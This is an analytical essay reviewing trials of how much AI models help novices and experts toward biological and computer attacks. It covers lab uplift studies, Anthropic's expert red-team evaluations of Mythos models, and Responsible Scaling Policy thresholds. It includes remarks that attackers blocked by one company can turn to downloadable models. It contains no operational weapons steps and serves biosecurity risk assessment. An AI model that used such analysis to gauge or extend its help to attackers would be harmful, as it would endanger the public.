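*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether AI helps with practical biology. The trial randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

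Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five tasks, which used a harmless virus and together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They weren't taught how to do the tasks, so they had to work out a method and choose the right materials from a stock list. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Three of the tasks formed the core of the work. Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three, compared with five of the 76 without it. Both rates were far below what the researchers had planned for, about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. The experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 27 and 12 per cent.

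AI seems to have helped most with a step that many people could manage without it. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, 69 per cent of people succeeded with AI (53 people) and 55 per cent without (42 people). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The 11 extra successes did not lead to more people finishing the core tasks, because the other two steps limited how many people finished. In one of these, assembling DNA, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials.

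Hong and colleagues also measured time, which few such studies do. People with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts, but there was no significant time saving on any other task or on the core tasks as a whole. The calculation counts anyone who never succeeded as having taken the whole period, so part of the six-day difference comes from more people succeeding rather than from people succeeding sooner.

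The trial was too small to rule out a benefit. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They had also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

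A gain of 1.4 times per task could matter a lot in a long project. If AI made someone 1.4 times as likely to pass each of five independent tasks, they would be more than five times as likely to pass all five. But the same analysis put the gain for all three core tasks together at only about 1.3 times, so there is little sign that the benefits multiplied.

The eight weeks came to about 156 hours of work, which a full-time attacker would finish in a month. The trial also left out setting up a laboratory and acquiring materials, two steps that could take an attacker a long time. It ended in August 2025, so it didn't test the much stronger models of late 2026. The trial is good evidence that the models it tested did not quickly turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about a team with years to work.

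A smaller pilot at Los Alamos, an American national laboratory, had a result more favourable to AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, a task that took about three days. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

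Everyone who failed could try once more, which makes the pilot a very small test of persistence. One more person in each group then succeeded, bringing the totals to four with AI and two without. (The paper reports three of five for the group without AI, but its own counts add up to two.) The group without AI therefore had fewer successes after two attempts than the group with AI had after one. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, though, so neither figure shows what people could do alone. Some users also complained that the AI's long answers slowed them down.

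### Beginners at a computer

AI makes a much bigger difference when the whole task takes place on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 beginners on eight sets of biology problems related to biosecurity. The study, from the AI company Scale AI and the research organisation SecureBio, gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Accuracy was about 5 per cent for people with only the internet and over 17 per cent for those who also had AI. Beginners with AI did better than experts without it on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

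The researchers collected participants' best answers at intervals, which shows how extra time affected their scores. On most problem sets, people with AI kept improving over the hours, while the scores of people without AI hardly changed. This counts against the idea that unaided people simply take longer to reach the same scores. But the comparison covers only hours, so it can't show how someone would do after spending two years on a degree course.

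One result favours the objection. On a long virology task, people without AI scored 58 per cent and people with it scored 53 per cent, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues think AI didn't help because they had given participants the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If so, part of AI's advantage elsewhere may come from finding the right source quickly. A patient attacker could eventually find that source in a library, so AI would only save them time. The result isn't very reliable, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

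These findings are stronger than those of earlier planning studies. In 2024 OpenAI and RAND each published a trial of attack planning with the models of the time, and neither found a statistically significant benefit.

### Trained biologists and the weeks they save

The objection is mainly about skilled people, but few trials have tested skilled people. The laboratory trials used beginners, so the closest evidence comes from planning exercises on paper.

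For its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons background 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for the ten people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete procedure, and ten of the 12 Mythos Preview users made at least four fatal errors.

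Whether fewer fatal errors save time depends on the team's ability to correct those that remain. Suppose a skilled team finds each error by trying the procedure and failing, which takes three months per error. Reducing the number of errors from 6.6 to 4.3 then saves the team about seven months. A team that can't work out why its procedure fails gains nothing until the number of errors reaches zero. The same improvement in a plan therefore helps skilled attackers more, even though, according to the objection, AI hardly helps them.

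| Trial | People | Time allowed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners | 39 four-hour sessions | Completion of core tasks, and time | 4 of 77 with AI, 5 of 76 without |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 beginners | Two attempts at a three-day task | Completion | First attempt: 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners | Up to 13 hours | Accuracy | Over 17% with AI, about 5% without |
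| Anthropic | Biologists with doctorates | 16 hours | Fatal errors in a written procedure | 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with an older model |

Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists, including virologists and biosecurity researchers, test what Mythos Preview could contribute to a catastrophic attack. The median specialist judged that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists rated it higher, as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, but nobody gave it the top grade. The specialists consistently said it could fit weeks of reading across several fields into a single session.

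The time saved depends on how often a project needs such reading. Suppose a 36-month project calls for ten reviews of three weeks each, and AI reduces each one to a day. The project then takes about 18 per cent less time, if no other work could have been done during the reading. That saving matters, but it is well short of the doubling in speed that the earlier examples assumed.

It is also an impression, since nobody timed the experts with and without AI. Several said the model helped most where the user knew least, and one warned that this might partly be because people fail to notice errors outside their own field. Another reported that the model had suggested technical solutions that would guarantee failure, and following such advice could delay a team by months. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people who used AI thought it less helpful at the end than they had in the second week.

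A comparison within the April tests supports the objection. Specialists working with Mythos Preview could consistently put together largely feasible attack scenarios. Ten biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had the same model and 16 hours, and none produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Anthropic assumes the specialists could already have made workable plans without the model. If that is right, the model mainly sped up people who had the expertise and did not make up for a lack of expertise in others.

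By September there was some evidence that AI could also replace expertise. In the crop-defence exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. The best generalist team also beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise.

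This was a defensive task on paper, and each biologist had an AI specialist as a partner. The generalists were also trained scientists. In a separate test, staff fellows with scientific training tried to plan a harmful agent with the model's help, and graders judged their plans only marginally feasible. Reviewers noticed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others carried them forward. The exercise suggests that AI can give a trained biologist knowledge from a neighbouring field, but it does not show that AI can give an amateur a biologist's training.

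### Does saved time cross a danger threshold?

AI companies have to decide how much help is dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards, and that decision depends partly on whether the help saves attackers time or enables them to succeed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known and new weapons.

A model reaches the known-weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out such help. In a trial described in Anthropic's February report, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for those with only the internet,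 but every plan contained critical failures. The company acknowledges that it is hard to tell from such scores how much a model would help with a complex project lasting months.

The new-weapons threshold changed in 2026. In April it covered any model that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make weapons far more damaging than the COVID-19 pandemic. Anthropic acknowledged that many models already gave such teams significant help in a literal sense, because they made people generally more productive. The company said this was not the danger it had in mind and that it would probably revise the text.

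It did so on 26 May. Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to new weapons. In practice, a well-resourced team would have to be able to use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists worldwide. "Well-resourced" means something like millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from top universities. The revision also lowered the required damage from far beyond that of COVID-19 to comparable or worse. In a brief notice, Anthropic (2026) said it made the change so that the threshold would better match the threat of concern.

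The old wording could include time savings, whereas the new wording covers success that AI newly makes possible. Consider a team that could develop a new weapon without any leading specialist in four years, or in two with AI. The model has not substituted for scarce expertise, so this team's gain would not count towards the threshold. But if the team resembles the group of twelve, halving its time raises its chance of finishing from 33 to 50 per cent. Like the objection, which assumes unlimited patience, the threshold sets no limit on how long the team may work without AI.

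The rest of the policy takes more account of speed. For models that reach the new-weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers show that attackers "will not become significantly more likely" to cause this kind of harm. Time savings could count under this standard, because a team that succeeds more often by finishing sooner is more likely to cause harm. The company also plans to keep its safeguards against known weapons, whatever it decides about new ones.

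Another threshold in the same policy is about speed. It covers AI that can fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-level research teams, and it lists weapons development among the fields where this would be dangerous. For now, Anthropic measures this only in AI research, where it looks for a doubling in the rate of progress. According to a footnote, doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, as the 36-month project also shows.

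Judging whether a model crosses the revised threshold is getting harder. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross it, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In the same assessment, the company said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It therefore disputes only that this help replaces a leading specialist.

Such judgements rely on small panels whose members sometimes disagree sharply. When three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a zero. Anthropic has also said, when discussing the less capable Claude Sonnet 5, that it is unsure how much AI may speed up weapons work by people who already have the expertise. One would need to know this to apply the objection to biological weapons.

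### Attackers who work on computers

AI can speed up a larger share of the work in a computer attack, because most steps take place on a computer and few involve waiting for deliveries or growing cells. If AI made 90 per cent of the work ten times faster, the whole operation would take 19 per cent of the original time by Amdahl's formula, so a 36-month operation would take about seven months. The tenth of the work that AI didn't speed up would take more than half of those seven months.

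These percentages are invented, and the speed-ups in RAND's trial of hacking challenges were smaller. A challenge with a known solution also differs from a real operation, in which an intruder may wait weeks for one employee to log in. But when attackers must use a flaw before their targets repair it, saving even a few hours can determine whether the attack succeeds.

Reports of real misuse support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* describes cases of people misusing its models from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic thinks AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources, across the whole sequence of steps in an attack. It considers this a greater risk than AI finding software flaws in large numbers, which is many commentators' main worry. If that is right, AI is shortening many steps at once, and Amdahl's limit matters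 less than it does for a laboratory project. More people should also be able to attempt such operations because they need fewer resources.

The cases include conventional weapons development and surveillance as well as hacking. According to a companion article by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, the people involved already see a benefit in using AI. In the team's own tests, newer models made steady progress on simulated weapons and intelligence tasks. Models that anyone can download were behind the best ones but often still worryingly capable, so an attacker blocked by one company may be able to use one of those instead.

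This evidence is a better guide to what attackers choose to do than to how much AI helps them, since using AI doesn't prove that it helped. A company can also describe only the misuse it detects on its own models, so skilled attackers who hide well are probably missing. Cases like these aren't a sound basis for estimating how much AI speeds up state hackers.

### Time savings, newly enabled success or neither?

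A trial's time limit can make time savings look like newly enabled success. If AI saves a few weeks and the deadline falls within those weeks, only the aided group will have succeeded, even though the unaided group would have finished soon after. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to let the unaided group continue until its members finished or clearly stopped making progress.

No published trial has done this for a whole project, so any classification is provisional. For beginners working on a computer, the results look more like newly enabled success, since people without AI hardly improved with extra hours, though some might catch up after months of study. For beginners in a laboratory, the results don't clearly show that either kind of uplift helped them complete the core tasks. AI apparently saved them several days on one task, but that task was not what stopped most of them.

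The reported uplift for experts looks mostly like time savings, as the objection predicts. But the evidence consists of opinions about planning and reading, and an expert team may spend most of its time on other things. The crop-defence exercise and the judgement about Mythos 5 suggest that AI is also starting to fill gaps in skilled teams. A team that would never have found the specialist it lacked could then succeed, when without AI it would have failed however many years it had.

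The evidence doesn't support assuming that AI halves the length of a biological weapons project. In the only large laboratory trial, the measured saving was six days on one task out of five, with models that are now more than a year old. Supporters of the objection can fairly cite that result to argue that AI has not yet changed such projects much. But it doesn't support the claim that the attackers would have succeeded anyway, because about 93 per cent of the people without AI did not finish the core tasks in the time they had.
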